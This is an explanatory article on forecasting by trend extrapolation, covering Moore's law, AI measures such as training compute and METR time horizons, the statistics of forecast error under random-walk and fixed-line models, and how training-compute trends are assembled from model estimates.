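# Extrapolating long-run technological trends: fits, time windows and the error in forecast dates

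## How a trend becomes a forecast

Trend extrapolation is a way to forecast a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve beyond the last measurement. The best-known example in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers apply the method to the computing power used to train a model, the efficiency of training methods, and scores on tests of ability. They usually want to forecast the year in which AI systems will reach some stated level.

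### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Many technological quantities grow by a multiple each year rather than by a fixed amount. On an ordinary graph, such a series stays close to the bottom axis for most of its length and then climbs almost vertically, so a reader cannot judge the early values or the pace of growth. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. On this scale, a quantity that grows by the same percentage each year forms a straight line, which a forecaster can extend with a ruler.

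There are three common ways to state the slope of that line. The growth rate, *g*, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. The yearly multiple, *m*, is the factor by which the quantity grows in a year. The doubling time, *T*, is the time it takes to double. Any one of them gives the other two:

g = ln m  and  T = ln 2 / g

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the computation used to train the most compute-intensive AI models has grown about 5x a year. The continuous growth rate is therefore ln 5, or 1.61 per year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 1.61 = 0.43 years, a little over five months. Five years of growth at this pace would multiply the computation by 5⁵ = 3,125, which matches the report's statement that training runs could use roughly 3,000 times more computation by 2030 if the trend continues.

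### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the forecast later called Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components per circuit would give the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also lowers the share of chips that work, so the cost per component first falls and then rises. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled each year, saw no reason to expect the rate to change much for at least ten years, and forecast 65,000 components per circuit in 1975.

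Moore's forecast was based on five data points. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, used a handwritten note of Moore's to trace them to particular Fairchild devices. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts: 1 in 1959 (a single transistor), 7 in 1962, probably 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965 or late 1964. Going from 1 to 58 components in six years takes 5.9 doublings, or about one a year. Sixteen yearly doublings from 1959 give 65,536 components in 1975.

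The individual steps are less regular than the line. From 1962 on, the number of components grew by factors of about 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7 in successive years. Had Moore extended only the last factor for ten years, he would have forecast about 12,000 components for 1975. That number deserves little weight because the devices' dates are approximate, but it shows how much one pair of points can change a forecast. Moore's article also implies slower growth. From his cost curves he read about 1,000 components for 1970, twenty times the 1965 value, which gives a doubling time of nearly 14 months.

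Moore's forecast was fairly accurate. He projected ten doublings over the decade, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine. The error is modest on a logarithmic scale. It means that chips had half as many components as projected, which amounts to a delay of about a year.

Moore (1975) revisited the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* and separated the sources of growth. Between 1959 and 1975, chip complexity had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly the packing of components into space that earlier designs had wasted. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would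 slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

In a history of the law, Mollick (2006) found that this second forecast had the right slope but the wrong level. Moore had expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to sustain the old pace for a few more years. Natural background radiation disturbed these chips, the product failed, and the slope changed almost at once. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick measured a doubling time of around 26 months, or 31 percent a year. These figures roughly agree if 31 percent is the annual change in the natural logarithm. Ordinary growth of 31 percent a year would take about 31 months to double a quantity, so it is easy to misstate a trend by confusing the two kinds of percentage.

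### The quantities in AI forecasts

Forecasters of AI mainly use five quantities. **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs have likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

**Algorithmic progress** is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that this compute halves roughly every nine months for image recognition. Researchers can seldom observe algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually infer it as a residual, the part of the improvement that extra compute does not account for. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects published estimates ranging from 3x to 60x a year.

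**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as the training compute that developers would have needed for the same performance if algorithms had not improved. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 25-fold gain from algorithms and a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute.

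Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so its exponential growth rate is the sum of theirs, and uncertainty about either one carries into the total. With training compute growing 5x a year, algorithmic progress of 3x a year gives 15x growth and a doubling time of three months, while 60x gives 300x and a doubling time of about six weeks. Multiplying the two also assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops this assumption and lets the factor vary with the amount of compute, so an estimate of algorithmic progress has to specify the scale it applies to.

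A model's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR estimates how long human experts take over each task, mostly by timing them, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the result describes the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and does not measure how long a model can work by itself. METR regards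 values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** gives each model a single score, which the research institute Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Because some models are tested on several benchmarks, the fit can place an old, easy test and a new, hard one on the same scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model's value can shift slightly when new data enter the fit. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time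 horizon. The ECI therefore behaves like the logarithm of a quantity, and forecasters plot it on an ordinary scale.

### The four choices

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster has to choose which quantity to measure, which data to include, which curve to fit and which threshold counts as the event.

A trend can keep its name while the quantity it measures changes. In 1965 Moore plotted the number of components per circuit at which each component was cheapest, and in 1975 he plotted the most complex circuits available. Others later applied "Moore's law" to the density of memory chips, the number of transistors in a processor and processor speed. Mollick concludes that the law is a series of different laws that replaced one another, and that much of its reputation for accuracy comes from these replacements. AI forecasters also have to choose which quantity to extrapolate, whether an input such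 as training compute or a result such as the time horizon. Compute is more concrete, but a forecast of compute is little help in predicting what models will be able to do without an estimate of how compute affects their abilities.

Moore's 1975 graph also shows how the choice of data can affect a trend. It contains no circuits from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that he wanted to show the potential limit, and that it had been hard to find products from those years that came close to it. That is a reasonable rule for a graph of the technological frontier. But the missing chips would have fallen below the line, as Mollick notes, and readers who saw the graph in popular articles took it for an unbroken history of chips in general. The starting date also determines which data are included. In an update of its measurements, METR (2026) reported doubling times for the time horizon of about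 196 days with data from 2019 on, 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on.

Forecasters usually fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant growth rate. Other curves can pass near the same points but diverge later. METR found that constant exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also decided against a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. The data showed no sign of slowing, and with only the early part of a logistic curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

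Moore fixed the year and read off the level, so he needed no threshold. Most AI forecasts instead fix a level and read off the year, which requires deciding which level matters. In a note published by METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors defends a linear extrapolation of the (logarithmic) trend to a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. He is much more hesitant about longer horizons. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so it is unclear whether a model with a three-year time horizon could replace someone who gets ordinary feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole project alone.

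To use an abstract score as a threshold, forecasters first have to convert it into a more concrete measure. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend three years, to October 2028, and then used a second fitted line to convert the projected score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

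### Few points, one history, long lead times

Moore extrapolated from five data points. METR's revision of January 2026 covered 14 models, 11 of them state of the art. Each data point is itself an estimate. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, before a correction in March that affected its measurements. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take a person eight hours or more, only five have a measured human time, and the rest rely on estimates. These long tasks most affect the results for the newest models, which are at the end of the trend line, where the forecast begins.

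METR obtains its intervals by resampling tasks and attempts at them, so they indicate how much the answer might change with another set of tasks. More tasks would narrow the uncertainty about each point, but nobody can rerun the years from 2019 to 2025 to see how differently AI might have developed. The intervals therefore don't cover how much the trend itself might change in future, and estimating that requires the statistics of forecast error.

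The lead time is often as long as the record or longer. Moore looked ten years ahead from six years of data, and the extrapolation to a one-month time horizon in 2030 reaches about five years beyond a record that begins in 2019. In that time, the causes of the trend can change, and people can act on the forecast. Mollick describes how chip makers built their production schedules around Moore's law, which helped make it come true. But the original rate of growth did not last. Extending the yearly doubling of 1965 for twenty years instead of ten would have given about 67 million components on a chip in 1985. In 1975, after looking at the separate causes of the growth, Moore expected several million for 1985.

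## The statistics of a trend and its forecast errors

A fitted line gives one value for each future year. To put an interval around that value, a forecaster also needs a model of how the data depart from the line. The two models forecasters commonly use have the same average path, but they imply forecast errors that differ several-fold at long lead times.

### Two models of a noisy exponential

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a quantity in year t, and g its average growth rate. In the **fixed-line model**, the data scatter around a permanent line:

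y(t) = y(0) + gt + e(t)

The deviation e(t) is independent from year to year, so a value far above the line this year gives no information about next year's. In a **random walk with drift**, each year starts where the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t−1) + g + n(t)

Here n(t) is the year's shock, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Adding up the steps since year 0 gives

y(t) = y(0) + gt + [n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)]

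Both models therefore have the average path y(0) + gt, but their noise differs. Each value in the fixed-line model includes only that year's deviation, while each value in the random walk includes the full effect of every shock since the start.

Suppose a quantity that doubles every year on average grows fourfold in one year, ending up one doubling above the trend line. Under the fixed-line model, the best forecast for next year is no growth, because the surplus is temporary and the line will reach the quantity's current level by then. If the quantity instead follows the random walk, the surplus is permanent and the best forecast is another doubling from the higher level.

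The fixed-line model assumes that one year's deviation does not affect the next year's, which suits errors in measurement. A random walk suits events such as a new manufacturing process or a delayed factory, which change the starting point for all later values. Most real series probably contain both kinds of deviation.

The choice between a fixed trend line and a random walk can matter even one year ahead. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted a fixed line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years, partly because materials had become more expensive, so the line's forecast for 2010 was well below the 2009 cost. The model treated the rise as temporary, and industry experts agreed. A random walk would have started from the higher cost and carried the full rise into the forecast for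 every later year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, prefer the random walk. In their tests on past costs, its forecasts were on average more accurate than those from a fixed line, especially at short lead times.

### How forecast error grows with lead time

A **confidence interval** is a range for a parameter, such as g. A **prediction interval** is a range for a future observation, so it has to allow for both the error in the estimate of g and future shocks. As the amount of data grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, but the prediction interval doesn't, because past data can't remove future shocks.

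For the random walk, Farmer and Lafond derive the size of the prediction error from these two sources. The forecaster has m yearly steps of data (m no longer stands for the yearly multiple) and estimates the growth rate as their average, ĝ. The intermediate values cancel out of this average, which leaves only the first and the last:

ĝ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster extends this rate from the last observation and gets y(t) + ĝτ. The true value will be y(t) + gτ plus the shocks of the next τ years. The difference is

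error = τ(g − ĝ) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)]

The sum of τ independent shocks has a variance of τK². The estimate ĝ is an average of m steps, each with variance K², so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², and the mistaken slope therefore contributes τ²K²/m. The past shocks that distort ĝ are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

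The table shows the results for twenty yearly steps of data, with all variances given as multiples of K². The last column gives the variance that an ordinary straight-line regression would report, on average, for the same random-walk data.

| Lead time τ | Future shocks, τ | Slope error, τ²/m | Total | Reported by a straight-line regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 5 | 15 | 2.4 |
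| 20 years | 20 | 20 | 40 | 3.4 |
| 40 years | 40 | 80 | 120 | 6.6 |

The two sources of error contribute equally when the lead time equals the length of the record. Beyond that, the slope error dominates, and the width of the interval grows almost in proportion to the lead time. At 40 years the standard deviation is about 11 times K (√120 K).

The regression's figures are so low because it rests on the fixed-line model. For the 21 data points that make up twenty steps, its error variance is

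s²[1 + 1/21 + (τ + 10)²/770]

where s² is the variance of the scatter around the fitted line, τ + 10 is the distance in years from the middle of the record to the forecast date, and 770 is the sum of the squared distances of the data points from the middle. The future enters this formula only through one year's deviation (the 1 in the brackets), because under the fixed-line model earlier deviations leave no trace.

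If the data come from a random walk, the regression also underestimates the noise. The fitted line follows part of the random wandering, so the remaining scatter is only about 1.5K² on average. The regression's interval is too narrow by a factor of about 2.5 at ten years, 3.4 at twenty and 4.3 at forty, and its standard error for the slope is about five times too small. Many published trends come with a slope and standard error from this kind of regression.

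The formula K²(τ + τ²/m) takes K as known, but a forecaster has to estimate K from the same m steps. With few steps the estimate can easily be too low. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with the Student distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails. For a 95% interval, the forecaster multiplies the standard deviation by 1.96 if K is known, by 2.09 if K is estimated from twenty steps, and by 2.78 if it is estimated from five.

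Moore's 1965 data are a good test case for a very short record. The five Fairchild devices span six years, and the steps between them give a K of about 0.18. For a forecast ten years ahead, the error variance is 10 + 100/6 = 26.7 times K², so the standard deviation is 0.92, or a factor of 2.5. Moore missed by a factor of about two, which is within one standard deviation. But K is estimated from only four steps, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 3.18. The interval around his forecast of 65,000 components would have run from about 3,500 to 1.2 million, a factor of 19 in each direction. If K had been known, the factor would have been about six.

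### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from data up to a past date and compared with what happened next. They used the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. Most of the records have 15 or 20 yearly values. The shortest, for the sweetener sorbitol, has 8, and the longest, for milk, has 79.

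For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, estimated g and K from the five steps between them, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They then moved the window forward by a year and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them with lead times of up to 20 years.

The raw errors cannot be compared across technologies, because yearly shocks to the cost of transistors (K = 0.24) are about ten times as large as those to the cost of milk (K = 0.02). Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, the rescaled errors come from the same Student distribution, whatever the technology and the lead time. Farmer and Lafond could therefore pool thousands of errors from series that are each too short to test the model alone.

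The pooled errors are far from independent because neighbouring windows share most of their data. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond used their model to simulate datasets with the same number and lengths of series as the real data, and ran the same hindcasts on them. They then checked whether the real errors fell within the range of the simulated ones.

The errors grew with lead time much as τ + τ²/m implies, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of a year with unusually fast progress to precede another. They modify the random walk so that a fraction θ of each year's new shock, v, recurs in the following year:

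y(t) − y(t−1) = g + v(t) + θv(t−1)

A shock of size 1 then eventually moves the level by 1 + θ. A forecaster who looks only at the size of the yearly changes underestimates the shocks' cumulative effect. For long records and lead times, the error variance rises by a factor of roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 best matched the hindcast errors, which gives a factor of 1.9 and makes the intervals about 38% wider.

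With this value of θ, the pooled errors followed the Student distribution closely. Between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets, depending on the measure of fit, deviated from that distribution by more than the real data did. With θ = 0.25, at most about 1% of simulated datasets did, and the fit was even worse with independent shocks (θ = 0).

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match these same errors, and changing it raises or lowers the whole error curve, so the agreement is little evidence that the model predicts the right level of error. A single value did work at almost all lead times from 1 to 20 years, which is stronger evidence for the model. Estimates of θ from the individual series average only about 0.25, so the fitted value of 0.63 probably makes up for other ways in which the technologies depart from the model.

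Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 steps to 16, roughly as expected if growth rates stay constant. This favours using long records for these technologies. At lead times beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat less than forecast, although few of the series are long enough to check this.

Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly steps they estimated a growth rate of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Even after the correction for autocorrelation, the 95% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from about −0.17 to −0.03, so there was little doubt that the trend was downward. The price in 2030 was much less certain. Their parameters give a median of about $0.15 per watt and a 95% prediction interval from about $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at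 least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also used the method to estimate the chance that solar modules would undercut a competing technology by a given year.

### Forecasting from time or from production

A random walk with drift predicts change from the passage of time alone. Adding information about what drives a technology might reduce the forecast errors. The best-known candidate is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft production, which holds that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles.

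Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with five alternatives, using the costs and production of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. One alternative was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another, Goddard's law, relates cost to annual production, and so to economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of the simpler laws. Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to the data from before a given date and scored its forecasts for later years.

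Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A combination of the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was removed from the comparison. Its extra variable had let it fit noise in the past data. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The near-tie arises because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series Nagy and colleagues studied. As Sahal first pointed out in 1979, the logarithm of cumulative production then rises linearly with time, so a forecaster can replace one with the other.

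Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the error formula to Wright's law. In their version, yearly shocks accumulate around the relation between cost and production. If X is the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, the error variance is

σ²[τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)]

where σ is the size of the yearly shock. When production grows at a constant rate, the fraction reduces to τ²/m and the formula is the same as before. If production grows twice as fast in future as in the past, the slope term quadruples. With twenty steps of data and a lead time of ten years, the total doubles from 15 to 30. Faster growth in production takes the forecast further from the range of the data, even though the number of years is the same.

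Lafond and colleagues also explained that cumulative production is so smooth because adding up many years of output evens out the fluctuations. By their approximation, if output grows by 0.1 a year in logarithms, the yearly growth of the cumulative total fluctuates only about 22% as much as the growth of output. In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's, but they had supplied it with the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

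When production is expected to keep growing at its usual rate, extrapolating costs over time (Moore's law) is simpler than extrapolating them against cumulative production (Wright's law), and about as accurate. If production growth changes, only the Wright's law forecast changes. Whether that makes it more accurate depends on whether production causes costs to fall, which Lafond and colleagues say the correlation has not established. The same uncertainty about causation applies to forecasts of AI performance from training compute.

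### What short records leave open

Fifteen or twenty yearly values are seldom enough to show whether shocks accumulate. Deviations eventually disappear under the fixed-line model but not under the random walk, and a short record follows few deviations for long enough to tell which is happening.

The difficulty is clearest with an intermediate model, in which deviations from the line fade by 10% a year, so half of a shock remains after about six and a half years. One year ahead, future shocks contribute K² to the error variance, as in a random walk. Five years ahead they contribute 3.4K², compared with 5K² in a random walk, and forty years ahead 5.3K², compared with 40K². A twenty-year record contains twenty one-year changes, for which both models give the same variance, but only four separate five-year periods and no forty-year period.

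Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series too short for unit-root tests, the formal tests for permanent shocks. Lafond and colleagues ran related checks that generally favoured accumulating shocks, but they warn that such tests are unreliable in small samples. The pooled hindcasts are stronger evidence, since their errors kept growing with lead time as they would in a random walk. However, they describe an average over many technologies and provide little evidence about any one of them. Farmer and Lafond could not establish that their model was correctly specified.

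A random walk with drift may also understate forecast errors, because its average growth rate never changes. Suppose instead that g shifts each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of K/10. Even if the forecaster knew today's rate exactly, these shifts would add 3.9K² to the error variance at ten years, 29K² at twenty and 221K² at forty. The last figure is nearly twice the 120K² in the table. Shifts of this size would be very hard to detect in twenty yearly steps.

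Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, forecast average economic growth over a long future period without assuming how persistent shocks are. Their prediction intervals keep their stated coverage under many models, including ones in which average growth drifts or returns only slowly to its mean. They illustrate the method with US data and lead times of 10 to 75 years. Diebold (2014), in *Discussion of Mueller and Watson*, credits the method with removing the effects of mismodelling short-run fluctuations and with including uncertainty about the parameters that govern slow movements.

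The approach is attractive for technology forecasts because it doesn't require a choice that the data cannot support. But its coverage is guaranteed only as the sample becomes large. With only a few years of data, the interval's width depends mostly on which kinds of slow change the forecaster allows for in advance.

### Applying the cost evidence to AI

The hindcasts may be a poor guide to AI because of the technologies they cover. About three quarters of the 53 are chemicals and only four are hardware. All of them lasted long enough for someone to compile their costs. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They applied this test to the full records, which included data no forecaster would have had at the time. A technology that improved for six years and then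 stalled could have dropped out of the sample, along with the large errors its stall would have caused. Lafond and colleagues, who use largely the same data, acknowledge that a strong sample bias is likely.

Farmer and Lafond have a partial answer. Their rescaled errors measure departures from each technology's own trend, so data on slow technologies can still be informative about fast ones. Their sample includes several trends that changed abruptly, and the errors reflect those changes. When they repeatedly removed about half of the technologies at random, errors grew with lead time in the same way. However, random removal cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole sample, such as the absence of failed technologies.

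I think the nature of the quantity is a bigger concern than the selection of technologies.

Training compute depends on how much developers choose to spend, so it resembles a technology's annual production more than its unit cost. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production departs systematically from exponential growth more often than cost does. Members of their research group now use S-shaped curves to forecast how technologies spread. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% prediction interval for world solar generation in 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold range.

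AI trends are also faster than any in the cost data. The fastest cost series, DNA sequencing, has a growth rate of 0.84 in absolute value, compared with 1.61 for training compute. Across the 53 technologies, K tends to rise with the growth rate. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relation in two ways, and extending the fits to 1.61 gives K values of 1.24 and 0.71. The gap is a good reason to estimate K from AI data.

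A random-walk forecast starts from the last observation, so any measurement error in that observation shifts the whole forecast. In METR's estimates of January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.2 doublings above the central value, or about eight months of progress at one doubling every seven months. Averaging over several recent models would reduce this error, but it would also treat some lasting changes as noise.

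These differences do not justify narrower intervals for AI. The expression τ + τ²/m applies to any quantity with a constant average growth rate and independent shocks, not only to costs. The hindcasts are further evidence that real errors grow in roughly this way and are larger than independent shocks would produce. Narrower intervals would require AI's shocks to be unusually small or to correct themselves. Shocks could correct themselves if developers plan around a trend, as chip makers did with Moore's law, because they may work harder when they fall behind it. But a forecaster would have to show this from AI's own record.

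That record is still short. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond did this work, has a programme studying how quickly AI spreads and how its capabilities improve, which should eventually provide more data. For now, a series from 2019 to 2025 has six yearly steps. Five years ahead, the formula gives an error variance of 9.2K², and uncertainty in the slope accounts for 45% of it. Ten years ahead, the variance is 26.7K², and uncertainty in the slope accounts for 62%.

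## How a training-compute trend is built

Training compute has the longest record of any series in AI forecasting, but most of its values are estimates. Developers seldom publish the number of operations used to train a model, so outsiders infer it from other facts. They then decide which models belong in the trend and fit a line to their compute values.

### Estimating one model's compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by the company that later released ChatGPT, set out two methods that researchers still use. One is to count operations. During training, a network makes a forward pass over each example to produce an output, and a backward pass to work out how its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and each step of the forward pass consists of a multiplication and an addition.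 This gives

training compute = 2 × 3 × (multiply-adds per example) × (examples processed)

The image-recognition network ResNet needed 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image and was trained on 128 passes through 1.2 million images, for a total of about 10^19 FLOP. In a standard language model, each parameter is used in about one multiply-add per token (a word or part of a word), so the formula simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

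The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, and OpenAI usually assumed a third. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. At one-third utilisation, that comes to 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, while counting operations gives 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI published both calculations for five systems, and they differed by at most about 40%. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

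These methods need inputs that many developers now keep secret. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. With compute growing 5x a year, these factors correspond to about 8, 17 and 25 months of growth. For 11 models whose training compute is undisclosed, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. Such estimates can fill gaps in a compute trend, but using them to test how well compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

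Independent errors in single estimates have little effect on the slope, because they largely average out over many models. An error that affects all models equally moves the line up or down without tilting it. An error that changes over time biases the slope. For example, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1x a year among 22 models with data on it. A forecaster who estimated every model's compute from its hardware and assumed constant utilisation would underestimate each year's growth factor by about a tenth.

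### Which models enter the trend

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 models published since 1952 and regressed the logarithm of training compute on publication date. To get a confidence interval, it resampled the models a thousand times, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, and refitted the line each time. The interval therefore allows for errors in the estimates and for chance in the sample, but not for uncertainty about which models should be included in the dataset.

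Sevilla and colleagues used a good deal of judgement in choosing which models to include. They looked for models with more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance in performance or a notable use. They chose models from 2020 on subjectively, because these had had little time to collect citations. They also removed models that used unusually little compute for their time and put those that used unusually large amounts into a separate "large-scale" group. They first picked this group by eye and then found a statistical cutoff that reproduced their choice. Training compute for the regular models doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022 (4.3x a year). For the 16 large-scale models, from late 2015 on, it doubled every 9.9 months (2.3x a year).

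Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with about three times as many estimates and tried several rules on the same database. The last column shows each rate extended for five years.

| Models admitted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 1,200x |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 4,200x |
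| Large-scale models by the 2022 cutoff | 2010–2024 | 3.7x (3.4–4.0) | 690x |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | 77,000x |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020–2024 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 3,100x |

The top-10 rule and the 2022 cutoff are both meant to pick out the frontier, and they cover the same years, but their intervals do not overlap and their projections differ sixfold after five years. A forecaster who reports only one of these intervals leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of selection method, which is larger than the uncertainty the interval covers.

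The fastest rate in the table, 9.5x a year, arose because language models started out small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, the training compute of the leading language models grew about 5x a year. Extending the 9.5x rate would assume that catch-up growth continued after the gap had closed.

Single models can affect the trend as much as the rule for selecting models. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go systems from 2017, used far more compute than anything before them, most of it to simulate games. Epoch AI put growth among the top 10 models since about 2018 at 4.2x a year without these two systems and 3.3x with them, because they raise the level at the start of the period. A trend in record-setting models is even more sensitive to individual models. Sevilla and colleagues counted seven records between 2016 and 2022 with the two AlphaGo systems and nine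 without them, since several later models then became records. They advise against fitting a line to records. With the AlphaGo systems included, their text gives a doubling time of one year, while their table gives 8.5 months, with an interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

For forecasts of the most capable systems, the running top 10 is the most sensible of these rules. It follows the frontier without depending on one record-holder, and Epoch AI's growth estimate stays between 5.15x and 5.44x a year when the number of models ranges from 5 to 20.

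### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's 2018 post shows how much can go wrong when a trend is built from a small selection of systems. Its chart had 15, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published information to estimate it. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold over the period, and the line of best fit gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5x a year.

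OpenAI did not project a figure for any later year. It wrote that the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive, but that past trends could not show how long it would last. It noted that the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. The limits were closer than that comparison suggests, because going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or five years at 3.4 months each if the price of compute stays constant. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) raised the problem of affordability within two months of OpenAI's post.

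In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled around the time OpenAI published its trend. Sevilla and colleagues report his finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas OpenAI's trend implied a more than 500-fold increase over the same period. Part of this stall comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than was typical for its time. From AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-3 in 2020, compute grew about 600,000-fold, doubling every 4.8 months on average. Growth had slowed, but the size of the slowdown depends on which model is used as the starting point.

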